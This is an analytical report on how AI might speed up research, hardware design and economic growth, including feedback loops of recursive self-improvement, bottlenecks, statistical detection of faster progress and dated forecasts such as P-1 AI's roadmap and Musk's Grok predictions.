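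Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain why generative AI might have a lasting effect on productivity growth. Many innovations raise growth only until everyone who wants them has them. The effects last longer for inventions that make research itself more efficient, for example by improving observation or analysis, and for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and prompt further inventions. They call the evidence about generative AI suggestive and consider its effect on labour productivity uncertain.

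AI might also change how hard ideas are to find. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. There are about 162,000 ways to choose three ideas from 100, and about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. If discovery depends mainly on such combinations, a field with more knowledge should have more to discover.

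People can't take full advantage of existing knowledge because nobody can master more than a small part of it. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. He cites research showing that scientists' papers have less impact the further they move from their previous work, and that this penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. The same is true of patents. Two brothers designed the first aeroplane, but by his count it takes people from about 30 PhD disciplines to design and manufacture a modern jet engine. A language model trained on the literature of all 30 might find combinations of ideas that no single engineer would.

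Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model AI in science as a better way to search such combinations. In their model, the gains vary by field and stage of research, and people still have to exercise judgement. Evidence from materials science seems to support this. Jones cites GNoME as an example of AI pointing researchers towards combinations they would never have tried, but chemists have found little evidence that the crystals it predicted are useful. Better recombination gives a field more candidates to test, which helps most where candidates were scarce and least where laboratories already had more than they could test.

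### Amodei's case for high returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects far more than a doubling or tripling of progress. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much further progress more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same.

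Amodei thinks the returns are limited. Cells take time to grow, data can be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and physics also limit progress. Still, he guesses that such an AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks the available intelligence limits how often they happen, because a small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly and often without much money. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of these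 discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of the AI could work on them at once.

The CRISPR example is persuasive because the missing step seems to have been an idea rather than an experiment, but such cases are easy to pick with hindsight. For every neglected idea that succeeded as CRISPR did, there may have been dozens that looked just as promising and would have failed in the laboratory, and a brilliant AI might have had to test many of them too. When the same people make several discoveries, the reason may be better laboratories and funding as well as greater ability.

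Jones replies to Amodei that if θ is −1 and AI can do at most half of human research tasks on a computer, even unlimited numbers of AI geniuses won't make progress ten times as fast. Telescopes and statistical software were already far better than humans at their own tasks, but he thinks other tasks kept limiting progress.

Amodei and Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei assumes that AI will go beyond analysing data and "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", using laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to run. In Jones's model, progress is 14 times as fast if machines are ten times better than today's and also take over 90% of human tasks, so Amodei's tenfold gain is possible. Much depends on how we count an experiment that AI chooses and a person carries out. If the person still has to do the slow part, AI has taken over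 only some of the task.

Amodei also expects limits to loosen over time, as AI invents ways around them. Better cell models might replace some animal experiments, and drugs with large effects need less testing than those that barely work. In Jones's terms, this would change the list of tasks, which is fixed in his model. Amodei accepts that some waiting will remain, and he is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one, because experiments take time, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and scientists need to learn from several attempts.

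In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter questions why the essay's geniuses should stay only slightly above human level, since AI progress need not stop at the level of top humans. The discussion quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects AI to help create more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. By Jones's figures, how much this dispute matters depends on how many tasks AI can do. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, going from machines 100 times better than today's to machines of unlimited ability raises the speed-up only from 3.4 to 4. If it takes over 90%, the speed-up rises from 59 to 225.

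### Slow sectors and the whole economy

Even a field that speeds up tenfold may do little for the economy, because slow sectors limit how much the economy gains from the results. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck" problem, since slow tasks also hold back research within each field.

Economists call the second part Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall. People buy more of what it makes, but usually not enough to make up for the lower prices, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it. Jones gives the example of combine harvesters, which have made corn very cheap, while restaurants still rely on cooks and waiters much as they did 50 years ago. Americans now spend far more on eating out than on computers, partly because computers have become so cheap.

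This means that the earlier arithmetic, which multiplied a field's extra growth by its share of the economy, overstates growth over long periods. Suppose industries that make up 20% of spending improve by 10% a year with the help of AI, while the other 80% improve by 1%. Suppose also that the harmonic average, θ = −1, applies to industries as well as to research tasks. At first, overall productivity grows by 2.8% a year. After 20 years, the fast industries account for only about 10% of spending, and overall growth has fallen to 1.9%. After 40 years, they account for about 4%, and growth is 1.4%. The fast industries are still improving by 10% a year, but their products have become so cheap that further improvement adds little to overall growth.

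The value of θ for industries is an assumption here, and weaker bottlenecks would slow the decline. AI could also improve some industries that earlier technologies barely helped. Jones thinks it may suit services particularly well, because much of the work in medical diagnosis, law and driving is mental. A large fall in the cost of those services could do more for overall growth than another large fall in the price of computing. But a system that designs better pumps and valves isn't aimed at services, and a better oven does little to make waiters more productive.

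People would notice an economic speed-up far smaller than tenfold. Jones considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, a factor of 1.44. He calculates the same factor for AI with unlimited ability at half the tasks machines do today. To raise growth that much, AI would have to speed up research across most of the economy and keep improving as ideas got harder to find. If growth stayed at 2.6% for 150 years, living standards would be nearly 50 times as high as today's, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

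## Whether AI-designed chips, robots and factories would speed up further design

Engineers use some products to design or make others, so improving those products can speed up further design or production. A faster chip runs the software used to design its successor, a better instrument lets researchers test more candidates in a week, and a robot can help build the factory that makes more robots. Most products, such as ovens, have no such effect. Good's 1965 argument was about machines that design machines, but similar reasoning applies to any *feedback loop* in which AI-designed products make further design or production faster. These loops are the best reason to expect a lasting change in the pace of progress rather than a single jump.

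### When a gain sustains itself

How much a loop adds depends on its *return*, the size of the next round's gain as a share of this round's. Suppose AI makes chip design 10% more productive, and the resulting chips make the next round of design another 7% more productive. The return is 0.7, so the round after that adds 4.9%. The gains shrink towards nothing, and their sum is

10% × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 10% / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 33%

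With a return of 1.1, each gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

| Round | Gain, return of 0.7 | Total so far | Gain, return of 1.1 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 22% | 12% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 32% | 24% | 159% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 33% | 61% | 573% |

The totals simply add the gains. Compounding them would make both columns somewhat higher, but the first would still level off.

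A loop therefore sustains itself only if each round's improvement leads to one at least as large in the next round. A weaker loop can still speed up progress. Suppose engineers find a new 10% gain every year by other means, and each round takes a year. If the return is 0.7, each gain leads to another 0.7 times as large the following year. These further gains add up until the field improves by about 33% a year instead of 10%, and it keeps that pace for as long as the engineers keep finding their 10%.

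The length of a round matters as much as the return. Ten rounds take two and a half years if each lasts three months, but 30 years if each lasts three years.

### Better algorithms

The fastest loop is in software, because nobody has to manufacture anything. If an AI system finds a more efficient way to train AI systems, its developer can use the same chips to train a more capable system, which can look for the next improvement. AI companies now release new models every few months, so one round of this loop may take well under a year.

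Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this loop sustains itself. They measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little computing it needs to train a model to a given level, and a model's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score based on many benchmarks. In their model,

return = a × b × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
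|---|---|---|
| a | Percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1% | About 1 |
| b | Proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point | Not measured |
| c | ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient | About 6.5 |

They set a at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. The return then exceeds 1 if b is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

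Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9%, based on a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. This corresponds to a return of about 0.6, so an initial 10% gain would eventually grow to roughly 25%.

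The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey of engineers about their own work, and research also needs computing for experiments. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the benefit of each point seems to be rising. If productivity rose by half over the first 12 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last four, each of those last four points would have raised productivity by about 28%, nearly twice the threshold.

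The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training become three times as efficient each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times a year across all stages. If that is right and research resources still triple each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a benefit of 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But research resources may also be growing faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It is a reasonable best guess that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but a different choice among published estimates could reverse that conclusion.

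A more direct way to find b is to have AI systems do the research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models start from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest before then. Because the contest is small and already highly optimised, the test results may understate what AI can do on a large system with more room for improvement.

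Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that a system needs. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on that process then saves almost no computing. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

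The software loop could also sustain itself without helping engineers much. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but remain mediocre at tasks that are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The loop could lead to Eremenko's starships only if it also made AI better at physical design.

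### Better chips

A new algorithm runs on existing chips, but somebody has to make and install a new chip. New generations of AI chips usually come one to two years apart.

This loop already exists at Google, which says it uses AlphaChip's layouts and a circuit change from AlphaEvolve in the chips that train its AI models. Google has not published how much either improved the chips. A separate software change from AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. If each gain led to another 0.7 times as large, a gain of that size would eventually add up to 3.3%.

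Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from buying more chips. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year. At that rate, a 1% gain is worth

ln(1.01) / ln(3.3) ≈ 0.008 years

or about three days of growth.

Chips may nonetheless determine how far the software loop can go, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett write that a self-sustaining software loop would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but they think it is unlikely because research also needs experiments. In American manufacturing, labour and equipment can partly replace each other, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.7. This corresponds to θ ≈ −0.43 in Jones's model, a weaker bottleneck than his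 main case of −1. According to Erdil and Barnett, the same elasticity in research would still stop a software loop before it had made algorithms ten times as efficient. For example, if computing takes half of a research budget, unlimited research effort would speed up progress only about fivefold with this elasticity.

Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and manufacturing may be a poor guide to it. Another reason to expect the two loops to depend on each other is evidence, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. If new algorithms help only with more computing power, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year,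 and might find other kinds if they didn't.

Money also links the loops. A better AI model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which train a better model. In the version of their model that includes this spending loop, Cunningham and colleagues show that the loops' returns add together. A software loop with a return of 0.6 and a spending loop with a return of 0.5 could sustain themselves together, although neither could alone. They have not estimated the spending loop's return, and AI companies currently pay for most of their computing with investors' money rather than revenue.

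Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy, where research in one sector can improve research in another. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a "singularity", meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. The result shows how little automation outside software might be needed, but the simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, which it can't yet.

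### Faster tests

An automated laboratory may test new molecules every week, but its feedback loop takes longer. Each round produces better drug candidates, which don't make the next test any faster. A feedback loop requires results that improve either the AI that chooses the next experiments or the equipment that carries them out.

Improving the AI is quicker than improving laboratory equipment. A laboratory can retrain a model on each batch of results, perhaps within weeks, and then run fewer tests on candidates that won't work. Designing, building and calibrating a better microscope or robot arm could easily take a year or more. There seem to be no published measurements of how much either improvement speeds up design. The gains from better model accuracy are limited, because a model that already predicts most results correctly can't save many more tests.

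The development of self-driving cars shows how slow such a loop can be. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Better driving software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours, but the cars took over two decades because their developers could not safely expand testing much from one round to the next.

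Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limit applies wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy. A laboratory that tests materials or cells doesn't face this limit, so its loop could run much faster. But much of the laboratory's work is physical. Erdil and Barnett went through a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. These are their own judgements, but it is hard to see how a model could handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples without a robot or a technician.

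### Robots and factories that make more of themselves

In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill, two researchers at the organisation Forethought, discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and factories build more robots and factories without people. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

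Copying a factory doesn't require a discovery, though it takes much longer than changing a program. Each improvement to software uses up an idea, and the next may be harder to find. A second robot factory built to the same plans makes as many robots as the first, unless it runs short of materials, energy or land. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models by Trammell and Korinek, finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

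The speed depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × (value of equipment) / (value of new equipment made per year)

A fully automated factory with $100 million of equipment would double in size in about a year if it could make $70 million of new equipment annually and put it to work immediately. If each addition took two years to build, doubling would take about two years.

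Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose. To double every week, the $100 million factory would have to make new equipment at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year, by the formula above. Bacteria double much faster than that, so this rate doesn't violate the laws of physics, but no factory comes close to it. Weekly doubling also couldn't last, because a year of it would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion.

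Robot production across all types currently doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The time needed to build new factories delays any faster growth. Most parts are plentiful, but a shortage of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is still about 30 times current output. Manufacturers would need almost 15 years to reach that limit at the average rate of growth, and about five at Binder's rate. Epoch AI expects the supply of reducers to grow with demand.

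These figures show how fast industry grows while people still build the factories and do much of the work inside them, so they don't measure the return of a loop. Better design could help robots replace those people, for example with a robot whose joints need no precision reducers, or one that other robots can easily assemble. Such a design might do more for growth than a stronger or more graceful robot.

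An industrial explosion would also differ from the change Eremenko describes, because it could increase output without improving products. An economy could double its output every year while making products that people had designed decades earlier. Performance would improve faster if the extra output paid for more laboratories, prototypes and computing. That would help most where money can speed up the stages after design.

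### Whether research comes first, and how fast anything spreads

Erdil and Barnett also expect very fast growth, perhaps ten times today's rate or more, but they don't think most of it will come from AI doing research or design. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or 20%, to public and private research and development. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Companies also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so automating other work should be worth more than automating research.

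This accounting probably understates the value of design. When an airline replaces an old aircraft with a more efficient one, the statistics count the purchase as investment, even though the airline bought the new aircraft for its better design. If factories could have bought only the machines of 1988, investment would have raised productivity much less. Erdil and Barnett accept that new technology is essential to long-run growth and that the data may miss some of research's effects, but they doubt that research explains most productivity growth.

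Erdil and Barnett disagree with Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about whether AI could automate nearly all software research while it can do only a little of the work elsewhere. If it could, automated research could set off rapid growth. Erdil and Barnett think that an AI able to do everything a researcher does could already do most other jobs, and that a feedback loop confined to software would soon run short of computing power. They describe robots and AI spreading through the economy much as Binder does, except that Binder starts with AI that can already do all human mental work.

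Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with all of them about how long inventions take to come into wide use. They say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, since organisations still have to build applications, change how they work and learn what can go wrong. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so this learning may have to happen separately in each industry or even each company. They expect wide adoption to take decades, as it did with electric motors. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but the survey shows that many people can try a tool without relying on it for much of their work.

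The argument is strongest for products that many independent organisations have to adopt, or that could kill somebody. It is weaker for the loops themselves, because an AI company can use a better algorithm the same week it finds it, and a robot manufacturer can put its robots in its own factory without persuading anybody else. If a few companies owned most of a loop, it could run quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

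AI-designed factories would still need land, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A software loop can continue for a while on existing chips, but factories that build more factories need new sites.

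## Measuring a change of pace and forecasting its date

If AI made a branch of engineering advance faster, people could still take years to notice, because technologies improve unevenly from year to year and many statistics about them are published late. Anyone who forecasts such a change also has to define what would count as one.

### What each measure captures

The most direct measure of pace is a performance or cost curve, which tracks one number over time, such as the fuel an engine burns per unit of thrust. Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over a similar period, and the price of coal has had no long-term trend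 in 150 years.

It is hard to find a unit of progress that keeps its meaning for decades. Television sets have improved enormously, but their price alone doesn't show it. Rules that made power stations cleaner and safer look like a step backwards on a cost curve. An engine that burned the same amount of fuel but made half the noise would show no progress on a fuel curve.

Bezos wants to cut development time, which measures how soon a product arrives but not how good it is. The results also come slowly, since CFM's LEAP engine took eight years to go from launch to airline service. Averaging only finished programmes can mislead. If someone in 2030 averages the engine programmes that began after 2026 and have already finished, none can have taken more than four years, so the average will be low even if nothing has changed. A fair comparison follows every programme from its start, including the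 unfinished ones.

Patents appear sooner, but a patent shows only that an invention was new, not that it was better than what people already had. AI can also help companies write patent applications, so the number of patents could rise without any rise in useful invention.

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. It covers every industry and reflects an invention only after people start using it. But it also rises when managers improve or workers move to better companies, and the total doesn't show why it rose.

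| Measure | What it captures | Delay | How well it can credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance or cost curve | How good or cheap products are | A year or two after they go on sale | Fairly well, if companies record which designs came from AI |
| Development time | How soon products arrive | The length of a programme | Well, if a company assigns projects to AI at random |
| Patents | Inventions that somebody wanted to protect | Often two years or more before a grant | Poorly, since AI also affects the paperwork |
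| Total factor productivity | Output of the whole economy | Years of adoption, then revisions to the data | Very poorly |

### How fast technologies usually improve

Researchers have good long-run measurements of performance for only about 30 technologies, which cover less than 15% of American patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate the rest. They sorted about five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields. They then calculated how central each patent is in the network of citations, meaning how often it lies on a path from earlier inventions to later ones. Fields with central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they benefit more from advances elsewhere. The estimated rate is

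k = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × (a statistical correction)

where X is the average centrality of a field's patents three years after their grant, on a scale from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues chose the two numbers to fit the 30 technologies with measured rates. A field whose centrality is 0.1 higher has an estimated rate about 1.9 times as fast.

| Field | Estimated improvement per year | Time for performance to double |
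|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment (slowest) | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Network management software (fastest) | 228.8% | 4 months |

The average rate of improvement is 19.2% a year, but a few very fast fields raise it. More than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% by less than 25%. Only 201 fields improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits, and the 20 fastest all involve software. The 10% a year used in many of the earlier examples is therefore ordinary for hardware.

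Some of these estimates could be quite inaccurate. In earlier work on the 30 measured technologies, centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounted for about 64% of the variation. An improvement of 14% a year seems high for a technology as old as the combustion engine. The drug figure is even harder to check, because hardly anyone has measured performance in clinical medicine over long periods.

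The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in the estimated rates, which is another reason not to use patent counts as a measure of pace. The centrality method gives each field a single rate for the whole period, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the pace changed within that period. Repeating it with newer patents would require waiting three years after each grant for citations to accumulate. The formula also comes from a time when people did nearly all the inventing and citing, and it might stop working if AI changed what inventors cite.

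### How long a change takes to show

Farmer and Lafond found that 53 of their 66 technologies had clearly become cheaper. Each technology's cost followed a steady trend plus a random yearly shock, and the shocks accumulated. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies that if a technology improves by 10% a year on average, its improvement typically varies by about 10 percentage points from year to year.

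The arithmetic is simplest with logarithms, because yearly changes then add up. An improvement of 10% is 0.095 on this scale, 15% is 0.140 and 20% is 0.182. Suppose the yearly figure varies by s = 0.10 around a trend that we know exactly. After n years, the average has a standard error of s/√n. A rise of size δ reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

n = (2s/δ)²

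A rise from 10% to 15% a year takes about 20 years to show, and a rise from 10% to 20% takes about five.

In practice nobody knows the old trend exactly, and has to estimate it from m earlier years. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors then gives a longer wait:

n′ = 1 / (1/n − 1/m)

| Improvement rises from 10% a year to | Trend known exactly | Trend estimated from 30 years | Trend estimated from 20 years |
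|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 years | 62 years | Never |
| 20% | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| 30% | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

"Never" appears because a small error in the old trend keeps growing as we project it forward. With only 20 years of history, that error grows as fast as the gap we are trying to detect. A 50% speed-up, which would matter a lot to an industry, could therefore go undetected in the cost record of a single product.

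These waits are optimistic because they give only a 50% chance of seeing the change. When the trend is known, an 80% chance takes about 41 years instead of 20, and 11 instead of five. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years, which in their model can make the wait up to twice as long.

A single excellent design can look like a change of pace. A design that is 50% better adds 0.405 on the logarithmic scale. Averaged over five years, that is 0.081 a year, almost the same as a lasting rise in annual improvement from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.087 a year. An analyst therefore has to check whether the gain came in one year or continued. Searching many fields can also produce false positives. If an analyst tested all 1,757 fields, about 40 would pass the two-standard-error test by luck alone.

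Tracking many technologies together reveals a change of pace much sooner than tracking one. If 25 technologies all sped up from 10% to 15% a year and their shocks were independent, the change would be detectable in less than a year, instead of the 20 years needed with one technology. But a rise in energy prices or a shortage of chips affects many products at once. If the shocks to any two technologies have a correlation of 0.2, the 25 provide only about as much information as four independent ones, and detecting the change takes nearly five years.

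Total factor productivity already combines everything, but a change in one field barely affects it. If its growth varies by 1.5 percentage points a year, a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 36 years to detect. In the earlier example, one field doubles its pace and adds 0.2 points to the economy's growth. That increase would take 225 years to detect.

### Crediting the change to AI

A trend may speed up for reasons unrelated to AI design. Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience, a pattern called Wright's law. Suppose the cost of a chiller falls by 20% whenever the total number ever made doubles. If that total doubles every seven years, chillers get about 3% cheaper each year. If demand from a boom in AI data centres makes it double every two and a half years, they get more than 8% cheaper each year, even if AI has not designed a better chiller.

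Experience is hard to separate from other causes of falling costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the running total of production usually grows very smoothly, even when yearly production jumps around, so forecasts based on experience are nearly the same as those based on a simple time trend. The two differ more when production changes abruptly. Singh and colleagues cite research finding that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the falling costs of military products in the Second World War.

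Companies could provide better evidence by recording how much of each design came from AI and deciding at random whether some projects use it. Without random assignment, managers may give AI the easiest products or try it first in departments that were already improving.

### P-1 AI's roadmap

Eremenko's 2025 roadmap for Archie is one of the few dated plans for AI that designs hardware. The plan, which he described to Sequoia Capital, increases complexity tenfold each year. It starts with cooling systems of about 1,000 parts, then moves to factory equipment such as industrial robots and lathes, then to cars and heavy machinery, and finally to aircraft with about a million parts. If the cooling pilot planned for 2025 is the starting point, Archie would design systems with 10,000 parts in 2026, 100,000 in 2027 and a million in 2028.

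Aircraft are therefore at the edge of the three years or so that Eremenko is willing to forecast. The roadmap gives dates only for kinds of product that people already design, and he gives none for starships or anything else that people cannot design. When asked what lies between Archie's first years and a superintelligence that builds a Dyson sphere on request, he said it was "difficult to forecast."

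In 2026 P-1 AI demonstrated Archie at the Computex trade show, on work that included support for a standard data-centre design from the chip company Nvidia. In July its partners were still makers of data-centre equipment, with cars and aerospace due to follow later in the year. There is no public evidence that Archie has moved from products with 1,000 parts to products with 10,000, and P-1 AI hasn't said how many parts its most complex product has. The company may be ahead of the roadmap in the markets it enters, since the roadmap put aerospace last, but a partnership with an aircraft manufacturer can begin with a part as simple as a bracket.

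Archie's reported level hasn't changed much either. In January 2026, Eremenko and Srivastava (2026) proposed using AI to relieve America's shortage of engineers in *China graduates 1.3 million engineers per year*. According to Antena 3's *China produce anual 1,3 milioane de ingineri*, a Romanian summary of the article, they wrote that properly trained agents could already perform like a junior engineer. Six months later, P-1 AI described Archie as being at the same level. This is only weak evidence of slow progress, because six months is a short time and "junior" covers a wide range of ability.

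The date for aircraft depends heavily on the assumed rate. If complexity grew threefold a year instead of tenfold, getting from 1,000 parts to a million would take 6.3 years, and Archie would reach aircraft in 2031. The roadmap would be easier to check if P-1 AI named a product for each year and said who had to accept the design.

### Musk's predictions for Grok

Elon Musk has given more definite dates, though he is less specific about what will be achieved. When his company xAI launched its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025, he admitted it had not yet invented any new technology. PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) reports that he expected it to discover useful new technologies "no later than next year", and perhaps by the end of 2025. Israel Hayom (2025) quotes him as saying he would be "shocked" if it had not done so by then. Scientific American reports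 that he also thought new physics was possible by the end of 2026.

Grok had discovered no publicly known technology by the end of 2025, though Musk had said only "maybe" about that date. His firm deadline is the end of 2026. The closest results so far are in mathematics. Kalak's *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* reports xAI's claim that Grok 4.5 helped a research agent find a counterexample to a conjecture about graphs (networks of points and lines). Musk said this took minutes, but mathematicians had not yet assessed the result. PulseAugur's *AI tool Grok aids mathematicians in five novel inequality discoveries*, an AI-written summary of a research paper, lists several improved mathematical bounds.

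These may be real discoveries, but a counterexample has no function, so it isn't a technology in any ordinary sense. No public example of a useful technology discovered by Grok has turned up, and the prediction looks likely to fail on a strict reading. But Musk didn't say how new or useful the technology had to be, or who would decide. On a loose reading the prediction could hardly fail, because xAI could count a slightly faster piece of software as a success.

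### What general AI forecasts date

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence attract more attention than forecasts of AI design, but they concern a different ability. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

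Those dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that a median probability of 80%, which with the median date implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, so these dates may be too late.

In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires success on a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests. The second also requires a machine to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. That task is closer to the physical world than most AI tests, but it does not test whether the machine can design a car.

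In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as a target rather than a forecast for an automated AI researcher. The AI Futures Project focuses its forecasts on when AI could automate coding and AI research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

None of these forecasts gives a date for a physical design that beats the best human one, or for faster progress in any branch of hardware. AI could be better than nine out of ten engineers and still fall short of the best team in an industry. It could also design better engines than that team for several years before any of them entered service. The dates are most useful as rough guides to when superior design, the first step toward faster progress, might become common.

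### Why METR's trend may not carry over to hardware

Kokotajlo and colleagues' estimate builds on measurements by METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and finds the length of task that each model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

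This line can be extended to engineering. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Bezos's job for 100 engineers over ten years amounts to 1,000 working years, which is another ten doublings. At four months per doubling, all 17 would take less than six years, so AI would manage the whole job by around the end of 2031.

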